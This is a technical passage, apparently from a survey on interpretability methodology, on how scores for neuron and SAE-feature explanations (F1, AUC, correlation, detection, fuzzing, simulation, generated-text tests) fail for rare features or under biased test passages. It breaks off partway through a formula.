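| IoU | inputs both covered and activating, divided by inputs that are either | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | how closely labels and activations rise and fall together over all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Cosine similarity | the same as correlation, but without first subtracting the averages | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| AUPRC | average precision as a looser cutoff for "covered" raises recall | 95.6% | 99.5% |

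Precision, inverse AUC and mean activation difference often fail to fall when an explanation becomes too narrow. Recall, AUC and top-and-random correlation have the same problem with explanations that become too broad. Of the 18 scores tested, only F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC passed for both errors.

Some of the failures follow from the definitions of recall and precision. Adding labels can never lower recall, because every activating input that the explanation covered is still covered. Deleting labels at random doesn't change precision on average, so precision falls for about half the neurons by chance.

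A score can pass a test on average but do poorly in one setting. When half the labels were deleted, F1 fell for only 57 percent of neurons in the final layer of a network trained to recognize places, while correlation fell for 99 percent. The cutoff for counting a neuron as active may be the reason. If the cutoff is so strict that an explanation covers far more inputs than activate the neuron, F1 depends almost entirely on precision and hardly changes when labels are deleted.

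Several of the failing scores have been standard in the field. Human raters who judge whether an explanation fits the top-activating inputs measure recall. The 2023 neuron study used top-and-random correlation, and Anthropic's researchers used a rank-based version. The rank-based score fell for only 59.8 percent of neurons when the labels doubled.

Huang and colleagues show how a bad explanation can get full marks on such a score. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". The original procedure scored explanations on five top-activating passages and five random ones. The explanation gets full marks unless "2001" appears in one of the random passages, which is unlikely. Among the 300 high-scoring neurons in their audit, the score's correlation with F1 was −0.1. The narrow range of scores would weaken any correlation, but ranking these neurons by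 score would still not have found the better explanations.

### Why rare features cause the failures

Most snippets in the corpus fall outside the explanation and don't activate the feature. If a score divides the number of errors by a total that includes these snippets, the errors barely affect it.

The broad explanation wrongly covers 3,000 snippets. They are 75 percent of the 4,000 snippets it covers, so its precision is 25 percent. They lower its AUC very little because they are only 3 percent of the 99,000 inactive snippets. With yes-or-no labels, AUC is the average of recall and the share of inactive snippets that the explanation correctly leaves out. That average is 0.985 for the broad explanation and 0.625 for the narrow one.

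Inverse AUC has the opposite weakness. The narrow explanation misses 750 of the 1,000 activating snippets, but these make up less than 1 percent of the 99,750 snippets it doesn't cover. If every activation has the same strength, inverse AUC is 0.996 for the narrow explanation and 0.625 for the broad one. The mean activation difference has the same problem because it also compares covered snippets with all the rest.

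These effects get stronger as features get rarer. The table shows how far each score falls from 1 when a perfect explanation goes through one of the label tests. The values come from formulas that Oikarinen and colleagues derived for yes-or-no labels and activations.

| Share of inputs that activate the feature | Accuracy, labels doubled | AUC, labels doubled | Inverse AUC, half deleted | F1, either test |
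|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.056 | 0.026 | 0.33 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.0051 | 0.0025 | 0.33 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.00025 | 0.33 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 0.000025 | 0.33 |

When a feature's frequency is 1 percent, as in the example, every score in the table falls by more than the required 0.001. At 0.1 percent, only F1 falls by that much. Most SAE features are even rarer, so a score that works well for neurons in a small image network can be nearly useless for them. A threshold below 0.001 would only lower the frequency at which these scores fail.

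AUC and inverse AUC fail in opposite directions, so one remedy is to combine them. Oikarinen and colleagues found that their harmonic mean passed both tests on simulated neurons at every frequency. Combining two scores that share a weakness, such as recall and AUC, did not help. In the corpus, the harmonic mean of AUC and inverse AUC would be about 0.77 for the narrow explanation and 0.76 for the broad one.

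### Neurons with a known function

Passing the label tests is necessary but not sufficient for a good score, so Oikarinen and colleagues added a test on neurons whose function is known. For example, each neuron in the last layer of an image classifier is trained to detect one category, so that category is its correct explanation. The researchers scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate explanation and checked whether the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones. A perfect ranking gets 1, and random guessing gets close to 0.

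Across ten setups, correlation did best, averaging 0.877. Cosine similarity averaged 0.867, AUPRC 0.841, and F1 and IoU both 0.814. Recall averaged 0.672 and top-and-random correlation 0.661. Correlation probably has an advantage over F1 because it uses the strength of each activation, whereas F1 needs a cutoff, and no single cutoff suits every neuron.

Precision averaged 0.804, almost as high as F1, even though it can't detect an explanation that is too narrow. Most of the wrong candidates probably named an unrelated category, which is easy to reject using precision. The test is harder for recall when the candidates include broader categories. When the researchers added 400 neurons for such categories in one setup, recall scored 0.083, compared with 0.940 for correlation.

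Those two figures used the dataset's own labels. When a model estimated the labels instead, AUPRC scored higher than correlation, 0.751 to 0.703. That setup is closer to work on language-model features, where a scorer model usually determines what an explanation covers. Correlation's lead may therefore be smaller in practice than in the averages. Oikarinen and colleagues also warn that neurons in a final layer may differ systematically from those in hidden layers.

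Cosine similarity also passes, but it depends on a neuron's average activation, which doesn't matter functionally because the next layer can cancel it out. When the researchers added 1 to every activation in a model of bird features, cosine similarity's result in this test fell from 0.90 to 0.04, and no other score changed. This should matter less for SAE features, which are inactive on most text and so have averages near zero.

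AUPRC is not better than AUC in general for comparing classifiers when positive cases are rare, though many researchers prefer it then. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove this in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They also show that AUPRC can unduly favour improvements in groups where positive cases are more common. If a feature is active far more often in legal databases than on ordinary web pages, AUPRC might similarly give too much weight to how well an explanation fits the databases and too little to how well it fits the web pages.

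### Real explanations don't lose labels at random

Deleting labels at random leaves some of every kind of input labeled, but a real explanation that is too narrow usually leaves out a coherent subtype, such as court rulings.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether using real categories instead of random changes affects the results, using an image classifier and WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. They replaced the random half of the labels with the largest subcategory of the correct concept, and the random additions with the smallest category above it. With real subcategories, correlation still fell for every neuron, and F1 fell for 92 percent of neurons, compared with 97 percent for random halves. AUC detected the broader categories 52 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for random additions, but it still clearly failed the test.

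This is reassuring, but the check did not separately test subtypes that activate a neuron only weakly. The legal feature from earlier shows why these subtypes matter. Suppose its 1,000 activating passages are part of a corpus of 100,000. Suppose also that the 200 contracts each have an activation of 8 and the other 800 legal passages each have an activation of 2. F1 counts any activation above zero as positive.

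| What the explanation covers | Recall | F1 | Correlation with activation strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| All legal text | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| A random half of the legal text | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Contracts only | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.89 |

Deleting half the labels at random lowers the correlation, as the missing-labels test requires. But dropping every court ruling, statute and will raises it, because "contracts" predicts strong activation better than "legal text" does. Correlation did best on neurons of known function, but it would rank the overfitted label higher here.

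That preference is a mistake only if the weak activations are more than noise. If they are, F1 gives the right answer with a low cutoff but fails when the cutoff is too high. For example, when only the strongest 0.2 percent of passages count as activating, "contracts" scores 1 and "legal text" scores 0.33.

A linear explanation that gives contracts a weight of 8 and other legal text a weight of 2 would raise the correlation to 1. For ordinary labels, reporting recall at a low cutoff alongside the correlation would reveal the missing 800 passages.

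### The cost of measuring both errors

Recall remains popular partly because it is easy to measure. A computer can find every activating input, and then someone only has to check whether the explanation covers a sample of them. To measure precision on existing text, someone first has to find the inputs the explanation covers, which can mean reading much of the corpus.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how many inputs each score needs. With probability 1 − δ, the error in an estimated ratio is at most about

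√(ln(2/δ)/(2m)),

where m is the number of sampled inputs in the ratio's denominator. Keeping the error within 0.1 with 95 percent probability takes an m of about 185. For accuracy, any 185 random snippets will do. To measure the precision of the narrow explanation, all 185 must be snippets that it covers, and finding that many by random sampling would take about 74,000 snippets. Accuracy is therefore the easiest of these scores to estimate, even though it is one of the least useful.

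Correlation over a whole dataset is expensive for the same reason. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimated that having three people label every image for one explanation would cost about $600. They reduced this cost by choosing images that were likely to affect the result, either because the neuron was strongly active or a cheap model predicted that the concept was present. To correct for this choice, they weighted each image by its probability under uniform sampling divided by its actual probability of selection. The method cut the number of labels needed by a factor of about 30.

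The raters also gave the wrong answer about 13 percent of the time, so for a rare concept most of the reported matches would be false. Combining several ratings of each image by Bayes' rule, with a low prior probability that the concept was present, cut the cost by another factor of about five. The total cost of the study fell from an estimated $108,000 to $720. Cheaper labels give researchers less reason to measure only recall.

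### Should the two errors cost the same?

F1 gives precision and recall equal importance, but a particular use may call for something else. The usual generalization is Fβ, which comes from a measure that van Rijsbergen proposed for document search in 1979:

Fβ = (1 + β²)PR/(β²P + R).

In the Fβ score, β is meant to express how many times more important recall is than precision (*Reformulating van Rijsbergen's Fβ metric for weighted binary cross-entropy*, 2022). A β above 1 penalizes narrow explanations more than broad ones, and a β below 1 does the reverse. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to choosing scores for medical image analysis, notes that most people leave β at 1 and recommends a higher value when missed cases matter more than false alarms.

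| Score | Narrow explanation | Broad explanation |
|---|---|---|
| F0.5 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| F1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| F2 | 0.29 | 0.63 |

The choice of β reverses the ranking, so it has to come from the intended use and not from the results.

An equal Fβ doesn't mean an equal cost, however. The narrow explanation makes 750 errors and the broad one makes 3,000, yet their F1 is the same. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) gives a formula that accounts for this:

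1 − Fβ = (β² × missed inputs + false matches)/(β²|A| + |E|),

where A is the set of activating inputs and E the set that the explanation covers. The top of the fraction is a total cost in which each missed input counts β² times as much as a false match. The bottom grows with the size of the extension, which makes the errors of a broad explanation look smaller.

With β = 2, a missed snippet counts four times as much as a false match, so both explanations have a total weighted error of 3,000. F2 nevertheless gives the broad one 0.63 and the other 0.29. Someone who can estimate how much each error matters should add up the weighted errors directly and use Fβ only when a score between 0 and 1 is more convenient.

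When β is very large, the score has the same weakness as recall and can favor explanations that are too broad. With β = 10, an explanation that covered all 100,000 snippets would score about 0.50, even though a reader would learn nothing from it. That is twice the score of the narrow explanation.

Missed inputs matter more when someone searches labels for relevant features, because a narrow label can hide a feature from the search, while a broad one only adds a candidate to inspect and discard. Still, the extra candidates can add up. In the collection of human-written labels that McCann analysed, 82 percent of features shared their label with at least one other feature.

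Recall also matters more to someone who treats an activation as evidence that a concept is present. *Scaling Monosemanticity* calls the reliability of that evidence "specificity", and Shen's system depends on it. When one feature activates on a trial's protocol, the system reports that the protocol mentions "histological or cytological confirmation of cancer". If the feature's name were too narrow, some reports would be false, whereas a name that was too broad would make them vague but still true.

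Precision matters more when someone uses a label to write text that should activate the feature, for example to test a monitor. Every prompt that fits the label but doesn't activate the feature is a failed test, and a narrow label may be good enough if text that fits it always activates the feature. One published score can't serve all these purposes, but readers can weight precision and recall for their own use if researchers report both, along with the cutoff for "activate".

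## Choosing the text on which to test an explanation

An explanation's score depends on the test passages as well as the formula. The figures in the previous section are for a whole corpus, but labelling pipelines usually test each explanation on ten to two hundred passages. A poor choice of passages can give an overfitted explanation a perfect score under any of the formulas.

### What the scorer sees and predicts

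Most pipelines use one or more of these tests.

| Test | What the scorer sees | What it predicts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | the explanation and a passage | the activation of every token | correlation between predicted and actual activations |
| Detection | the explanation and several whole passages | whether each passage activates the feature | share of correct answers, or a variant of it |
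| Fuzzing | the explanation and several passages with some tokens marked | whether all the marked tokens fit the explanation | share of correct answers, or a variant of it |
| Surprisal | the explanation, followed by a passage | the words of the passage | how well the explanation's effect on these predictions separates active from inactive passages |

**Simulation** is the original method from 2023. If a is a token's actual activation and p the predicted one, the score is

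r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²),

where ā and p̄ are averages and the sums run over all tokens in all the test passages. Multiplying every prediction by the same positive number leaves r unchanged, so only the relative sizes matter. Predicting a number for every token is expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of testing 100,000 features on 100 passages each, with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer. Detection would cost $588 and fuzzing $676, while simulation would cost between $3,600 and $18,700, depending on how the scorer gives its predictions. Researchers therefore tend to run simulation on only a few passages.

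**Detection** needs just a yes or no for each passage. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) defines the score as plain accuracy, the share of passages that the scorer classifies correctly. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses balanced accuracy instead:

½ × (active passages classified correctly / all active passages + inactive passages classified correctly / all inactive passages).

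The two scores are equal when the test contains equal numbers of active and inactive passages. Van der Ben and colleagues report an AUC instead, so three papers can report three different numbers as the "detection score".

**Fuzzing** checks individual tokens. In a correct item, the marks are on tokens that activate the feature. To make incorrect items, EleutherAI, the research group that released an early version of these tests in 2024, marked random inactive tokens in activating passages. The *Kronecker* pipeline takes half its incorrect items from activating passages and half from inactive ones.

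**Surprisal** involves no question at all. A language model reads the explanation z and then the passage x, and the score uses the gain

log p(x|z) − log p(x|z₀),

where z₀ is the placeholder explanation "Various unrelated sentences". The final score is the chance that a random active passage has a larger gain than a random inactive one.

These tests can give the same explanation very different scores. One Gemma 2 9B feature activates on "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because…". Its explanation begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", and Paulo and colleagues report that it scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. The scorer could match a marked "is" to the description, but such verbs are so common that it could not identify which passages would activate the feature. A high fuzzing score with a low detection score suggests that an explanation names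 the right tokens but omits the context in which they activate the feature. Another explanation, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the simulator had to identify which part of each address was active.

Neither detection nor fuzzing can reveal a mistake about how strongly a feature activates. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* demonstrates this with 80 synthetic features, each with two explanations that identify the same scenes as active. One of the two reverses which scene activates the feature more. A score that takes strength into account beat binary detection by 0.42 and a version of fuzzing by 0.76 at telling the correct explanation from the reversed one. A yes-or-no test would likewise be unable to check a claim that wills activate the legal feature more strongly than contracts do.

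### Fifty active and fifty inactive snippets

The invented feature from the previous section is active on 1,000 of 100,000 snippets. The narrow explanation covers 250 of those and nothing else, while the broad one covers all 1,000 and another 3,000 on which the feature is inactive. Suppose the narrow explanation's 250 snippets activate the feature most strongly. A researcher runs a detection test on 50 active snippets and 50 random inactive ones, with a scorer that applies each explanation perfectly.

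If the researcher uses the 50 strongest snippets as the active ones, the narrow explanation fits all of them. It fits none of the 50 inactive snippets, so it scores 100 percent. If the researcher draws the 50 active snippets at random from all 1,000, the explanation fits only 12.5 of them on average, and the score falls to (12.5 + 50)/100, or 62.5 percent.

The broad explanation scores about 98.5 percent in both cases. It covers every active snippet and wrongly covers 3,000 of the 99,000 inactive ones, or on average about 1.5 of the 50 in the test. In about one draw out of five, the test contains none of those 3,000 snippets, and the broad explanation also scores 100 percent.

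Testing on a random sample of the text that activates the feature therefore reveals that the narrow explanation is too narrow, but testing only on the strongest activations does not. Neither test reveals that the broad explanation is too broad.

The *Kronecker* pipeline makes an intermediate choice, taking its active test passages only from the upper half of the activation range. Here, that half would contain all 250 snippets that fit the narrow explanation, so the score would also be intermediate, at 75 percent. The paper also prints an explanation that did well on its test, with 0.84 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing: "Structural elements in discourse, including speech attribution, prepositional phrases, and formal contextual markers". Almost any passage contains a prepositional phrase, so a scorer that took this literally would accept nearly everything and score about 0.5. The scorer evidently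 read the explanation more narrowly than it was written, but another reader might take it literally.

### Measuring precision on a sample

A balanced sample also overstates precision. In the test above, the broad explanation covers 50 active snippets and about 1.5 inactive ones, a precision of 0.97. Its precision in the corpus is only 0.25, because one snippet in a hundred is active there, compared with half in the test.

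Weighting corrects this in principle. Each active test snippet represents 20 snippets in the corpus, and each inactive one represents 1,980. But the result depends on one or two snippets. The estimated precision is 1 if the test happens to contain no false matches, 0.34 if it contains one, and 0.20 if it contains two.

It is better to measure precision by sampling from the text that the explanation covers. Of 50 snippets drawn at random from the 4,000 that the broad explanation covers, 12.5 on average would activate the feature, which correctly puts precision at 25%. A fair test therefore needs a random sample of activating text to measure recall and a random sample of covered text to measure precision.

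In their 2023 audit of GPT-2 XL neurons, Huang and colleagues drew test inputs from text that fits the explanation, and found errors that the original scores had missed. In one of their examples, a neuron activates only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the original test's five random passages have only about a 0.5 percent chance (1 − 0.999⁵) of exposing the mistake. About half of the audit's inputs for this label would contain "2001". Across the audit, precision averaged 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. Pairing explanations with random neurons gave an F1 of zero, so the explanations did carry information about their neurons.

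### SAEBench's fourteen texts

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is a set of eight evaluations for comparing SAEs. One is a detection test, scored by plain accuracy, that uses 14 texts per feature: 10 random ones, the 2 with the strongest activations, and 2 drawn with probability proportional to activation.

Since most features are rarely active, the feature being tested will usually be inactive on all 10 random texts. An explanation that never predicts activation then gets 10 out of 14 texts right, or 71 percent. Its balanced accuracy would be 50 percent, the same as guessing.

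The label "contracts" for the legal feature would score much higher, although its recall is only 0.2. It is right on the 10 random texts and on the 2 strongest, which are both contracts, so it can fail only on the 2 weighted texts. Contracts account for half the feature's total activation, so each weighted text has an even chance of being a contract. On average the label is right on 13 of the 14 texts, a score of 93 percent, and one time in four it is right on all 14. The broad explanation from the invented corpus would average about 98 percent, since it is wrong on only 3 percent of random inactive text.

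Karvonen and colleagues built the test to compare whole SAEs, and they average the score over 1,000 features for each SAE. Averaging works well against the coarseness of a 14-text test, in which one answer moves the score by seven points. But it doesn't remove the advantage that narrow labels get from the choice of texts, because that choice favors them for every feature. The score is better suited to comparing SAEs than to deciding whether to trust a particular label.

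### Why held-out text can miss overfitting

Researchers usually test an explanation on held-out passages, which the explainer did not see. This guards against explanations that fit an accidental property of the passages in the prompt, unless the researcher picked the held-out passages in the same biased way.

As in the earlier example of the contracts, new passages from the top of the activation range fit a narrow label as well as the passages the explainer saw, so the gap that should reveal overfitting disappears. SAEBench comes close to this, because it selects both the explainer's examples and the active test texts by taking the strongest activations and adding a sample weighted by activation.

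Comparisons between ways of choosing examples also depend on how well the examples match the test passages. EleutherAI found that explanations written from examples across the whole activation range did better than those written from the strongest examples, and noted that this makes sense because the test passages also came from the whole range. Testing on only the strongest passages might have reversed the result. The whole range is still the better standard for a label meant to describe everything the feature responds to, unless the weak activations are noise.

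**Changing the activation level.** A researcher can report recall separately for strong and weak activations. In the invented corpus, the narrow explanation covers every snippet in the strongest quarter of the activating snippets and none of the others. A single average would not show this difference.

A lower score on weakly activating text does not prove that an explanation is overfitted. Paulo and colleagues found such a drop for explanations written from every kind of sample, though it was steeper for those written from the strongest examples. EleutherAI reports that weak activations tend to have less to do with a feature's apparent meaning, especially in smaller SAEs. Testing a second explanation on the same weakly activating passages is more informative. If a broader explanation covers them without also matching more inactive text, the first was too narrow.

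Measuring recall at each activation level takes more passages than most tests include. Paulo and colleagues used 10 passages from each of ten levels, which is enough to show a trend over hundreds of features. For a single feature, an estimate of recall from 10 passages can easily be off by 16 percentage points. Comparing the stronger half of the activation range with the weaker half, using 50 passages from each, reduces that error to about 7 points.

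A label can pass every test on the corpus that supplied its examples and still fail on another. If a feature responds to legal text in general but is labelled "software licences", testing it on court rulings would show that the label is too narrow. If a feature responds to "Tom" only after "Hello" but is labelled "Tom", the label is too broad, which would show up in text where "Tom" appears without "Hello" before it.

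Van der Ben and colleagues compared scores on the Pile, C4, Wikipedia and computer code from GitHub. For a small model, Pythia-160M, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four, but the scores of individual features varied widely. They point out that a feature with a different score on Wikipedia may be specialized for another kind of text, or the difference may be measurement noise.

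A researcher can check an explanation for overfitting by testing it unchanged on a different corpus and reading the activating passages it misses. If most of them are of one kind, such as court rulings, the explanation is too narrow and can be widened to include that kind. If they have nothing in common, a wider explanation is unlikely to help.

### Hard negatives

Broad explanations need to be tested on different inactive text. EleutherAI illustrates this with a version of the "don't stop" example, which served in 2024 as an early warning about overly broad explanations. Suppose a feature activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. Random inactive text rarely contains the word "stop", so it seldom contradicts the broad label. A passage about a bus stop would contradict it, but only text containing "won't stop" would show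 that "stop after don't" is too narrow.

The passage about the bus stop is a hard negative, which is text that resembles the activating text but does not activate the feature. In the invented corpus, the 3,000 snippets that the broad explanation wrongly covers are the hardest possible negatives. The table compares the earlier detection scores with the scores when all 50 inactive test snippets come from these 3,000.

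| Active snippets | Inactive snippets | Narrow explanation | Broad explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| the 50 strongest | random | 100% | 98.5% |
| random | random | 62.5% | 98.5% |
| the 50 strongest | hard negatives | 100% | 50% |
| random | hard negatives | 62.5% | 50% |

Only the last row shows that both explanations are bad. Adding hard negatives but keeping the strongest activations, as in the third row, is misleading. It makes the narrow explanation look perfect and its rival worthless, so choosing the higher score would select the overfitted label by a wide margin.

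A score on hard negatives does not estimate precision. The broad explanation misclassifies every hard negative, but it correctly classifies 97 percent of the inactive text in the corpus. Researchers should therefore report results on random and hard negatives separately instead of mixing them in an arbitrary proportion.

### Hard negatives from similar features

In a real test, nobody knows in advance which inactive text an explanation wrongly covers, but one place to look is text that activates similar features. EleutherAI took each feature's ten nearest neighbours, measured by the angle between their directions in the model, and used the ten strongest examples of each neighbour as negatives. Balanced accuracy fell from over 80 percent to about chance, and rose again when the negatives came from more distant features. However, similar features are often active on the same text, and EleutherAI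 did not remove passages that also activated the original feature. Some of the "negatives" were therefore positives, and the scorer was marked wrong for accepting them.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid this problem by using as hard negatives only passages on which a similar feature is active and the original feature is not. They tested 100 random features from an SAE for each of eight models. Qwen2.5-32B wrote one-sentence explanations and Mistral Small 24B scored them, then they swapped roles. The explainer saw the strongest examples and others from across the activation range. Each test combined up to 50 active passages, also from across the range, with up to 50 negatives, either random or hard. The table gives the average AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5.

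| Model with the features | Qwen explains, random negatives | Qwen explains, hard negatives | Mistral explains, random negatives | Mistral explains, hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 | 0.714 | 0.672 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.723 | 0.641 | 0.704 | 0.638 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.773 | 0.668 | 0.734 | 0.665 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 | 0.791 | 0.713 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.789 | 0.670 | 0.764 | 0.673 |
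| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.783 | 0.691 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.832 | 0.708 | 0.786 | 0.705 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 | 0.675 | 0.777 | 0.675 |

The score fell in all 16 comparisons, by between 0.04 and 0.16. With Qwen as the explainer, Gemma-2-9B lost almost half its advantage over guessing. Gemma-2-9B's features seemed better explained than GPT-2's on random negatives, where it scored 0.08 higher, but the two models were level on hard negatives. With 100 features from one SAE per model, small differences between models may be due to chance, but the drop is too consistent to be explained that way.

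Excess breadth probably accounts for much of the drop, but perhaps not all of it. Near misses are harder to classify even with a good explanation, and a scorer may misapply a condition that the explanation states correctly. Reading the near misses that the scorer accepted would help separate these causes, because an explanation that does describe them is too broad.

### When several features have the same label

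Ordinary detection tests also do not reveal when a label fits several features equally well. In a May 2026 study, McCann proves this for the extreme case, in which two features have the same label and are active on the same test passages. The two features must get the same detection score, however differently they behave on other text. In McCann's collection of human-labelled features, 82.1 percent shared a label with at least one other feature, and 40.3 percent with at least nine others.

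Some of this sharing is harmless, because features in different layers can represent the same concept. But of the 106 labels that occurred more than once, 46 were repeated only within a single layer. The label "she", for instance, belongs to ten features in the same part of the same layer. If these features respond to different uses of the word, the label is too broad for each of them. Of the 70 features with an additional note, 39 had notes with qualifications such as "mostly" or "except", which suggests that the experts who wrote the labels knew they were leaving things out.

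The figures come from human-written labels, so the rate for machine-written labels is unknown. McCann expects it to be at least as high and proposes a discrimination score that would be one way to find out.

### Test items that give away the answer

Even when the passages are well chosen, the way a pipeline prepares them can reveal which ones are active. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, reanalysed 1,001 fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 GPT-2 Small features. The software marked an average of 1.9 tokens in active passages and 3.6 in inactive ones because it applied a different rule to each. Chen wrote a program that only counts the marks and ignores the explanation and the text. Given the number of marks that the inactive passages carry, the program reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the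 explanations. A version that had to infer that number from the marks still scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

Simulation tests contain similar clues. Neuronpedia's examples for these features are 17 tokens long, and in 91 percent of the active ones the strongest activation is on the middle token. Predicting 1 for that token and 0 for all others gives a correlation of 0.73 without any explanation. OpenAI's original test sets mix top-activating and random passages. For 400 neurons from those sets, a predictor given only each passage's average activation, with no information about individual tokens, reached a correlation of 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations, which used the explanations.

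The clues make absolute scores hard to interpret, since 0.84 is unimpressive on a test where counting marks earns 0.97. But the language models may not have been exploiting the clues. When Chen rearranged the marks so that counting them was no better than guessing, the score from Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001. Chen also found no proof that the clues had changed the ranking of features.

Chen recommends reporting the best result a rule can achieve without the explanation, and cutting passages so that the active token can appear anywhere in them. Another useful control is to give the scorer an explanation of a different feature. On passages cut at random positions, one commercial model's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 when given the right explanation and at 0.013 when given a wrong one. This control shows that the scorer is using the explanation, but it is an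 easy test to pass. The explanation "contracts" would beat a random one for the legal feature by a large margin and still miss four-fifths of the text that activates the feature.

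## Testing an explanation with generated text

Searching a corpus for text that fits an explanation is slow, so researchers often have a language model write that text instead. The model receives only the explanation, such as "contract clauses", and writes a few texts that fit it. The researcher then runs those texts through the model that contains the feature and records the feature's activations. If the feature stays inactive, the explanation is probably false or too broad.

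The 2023 audit by Huang and colleagues combined this kind of test with a separate measurement of recall, but many later studies omitted the recall measurement.

### Why narrow explanations pass

If the writer follows its instructions, every generated text fits the explanation, so the share of texts that activate the feature estimates the explanation's precision. Estimating recall also requires text that activates the feature but doesn't fit the explanation, which the writer is not instructed to produce.

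The invented feature from the earlier sections is active on 1,000 of 100,000 snippets. The table shows what would happen if a model wrote ten texts for each explanation, drawing evenly from everything the explanation covers. The AUC is the chance that a generated text has a higher activation than a random snippet, with ties counting half. For simplicity, all activations are equally strong in this example.

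| Explanation | Generated texts that activate the feature | AUC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow (covers 250 activating snippets) | 10 of 10 | 0.995 | 0.25 |
| Correct (covers all 1,000) | 10 of 10 | 0.995 | 1 |
| Broad (covers all 1,000 and 3,000 others) | 2.5 of 10 on average | 0.62 | 1 |

The test detects the broad explanation but cannot distinguish the narrow one from the correct one. Oikarinen and colleagues draw the same conclusion about all scores of this kind. The prompts label only the generated texts, so the concept labels are incomplete and the scores fail the missing-labels test.

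Some broad explanations also pass the test, because language models tend to write typical examples. A model asked for sentences about animals will probably write mostly about dogs and cats, so "animal" will look like a good label for the pets neuron. A correct explanation can fail if the feature activates only in a context that short generated sentences lack. Tian and colleagues' sensitivity measure, which uses texts generated from a feature's examples without an explanation, can help identify such features.

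### From image models to language models

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, turned the idea into a benchmark for image models. An image generator draws pictures from a neuron's explanation, and the benchmark compares the neuron's activations on them with its activations on ordinary control images. One score is the AUC, as defined above. The other is the mean activation difference,

MAD = (mean on generated images − mean on control images) / standard deviation on control images.

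To check their benchmark, Kopf and colleagues tested output neurons, whose correct labels are known, in four image classifiers. Correct labels had average AUCs of 0.98 or 0.99, and randomly chosen labels had 0.44 to 0.49. The benchmark can therefore distinguish correct labels from unrelated ones, but they did not test labels that name only part of what a neuron detects. MILAN's labels for hidden-layer neurons averaged less than 0.65. Some, such as "white areas" and "nothing", are hard to draw, so the low scores may be partly due to the image generator.

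Researchers have since used generated images to search for labels as well as to grade them. In *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes a concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on them is the concept's score. The language model uses the scores so far to propose another concept, and the process runs for ten rounds. The search can move from "pool table" to "weightlifting" because pictures of weightlifting activate the neuron more.

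To counter labels that are too specific, a final step generates a broader concept that summarizes the best three, such as "physical exercise", but the method returns it only if it has the highest average activation. This rule would pick the wrong label for the legal feature, which has an activation of 8 on contracts, which are a fifth of the text that activates it, and 2 on the rest. "Contracts" would average 8, while "legal text" would average 3.2 if the generated texts matched the natural proportions.

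LINE's labels had an average AUC of 0.95 on the CoSy benchmark, higher than those of three earlier methods. Zaigrajew and colleagues also tested the labels on natural images, using a second model to estimate how well each image matched the label. The correlation between those estimates and the neuron's activations was between 0.03 and 0.08. It was low for all the methods, perhaps because the concepts are rare and the estimates noisy, so the ranking is more informative than the size. LINE ranked first on four of six networks. On the two networks trained to recognize places, an older method called Describe-and-Dissect had a lower AUC but a higher correlation:

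| Network trained on places | LINE, AUC | Describe-and-Dissect, AUC | LINE, correlation | Describe-and-Dissect, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.051 | 0.064 |
| ResNet50 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.036 | 0.057 |

A method can therefore outperform others on generated images but do worse than them on natural ones. We would expect this if some of its labels were too narrow, though other errors could have the same effect.

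*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) applies the CoSy scores to language models, with ten generated texts per description. PRISM sorts a feature's strongest passages into five clusters and describes each cluster. For GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of the five descriptions had an average AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.64 for the single descriptions that GPT-4 wrote in 2023. But picking the best of five raises the score even when the descriptions are wrong. When the researchers gave each neuron descriptions written for other neurons, the best of five still averaged 0.65. Averaged over all five, the real descriptions scored 0.65 and the swapped ones 0.52. A feature can also get a high best-of-five score when only one cluster is described accurately, so the score doesn't measure how well the descriptions cover the rest.

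### The four FADE scores

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) combines generated text with natural text and with experiments that change the feature's activation, and gives each description four scores.

**Clarity** uses generated text. An evaluating model receives 15 requests for texts that express the description, and the comparison set is a collection of more than five million natural sentences. The score is

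clarity = |2 × AUC − 1|,

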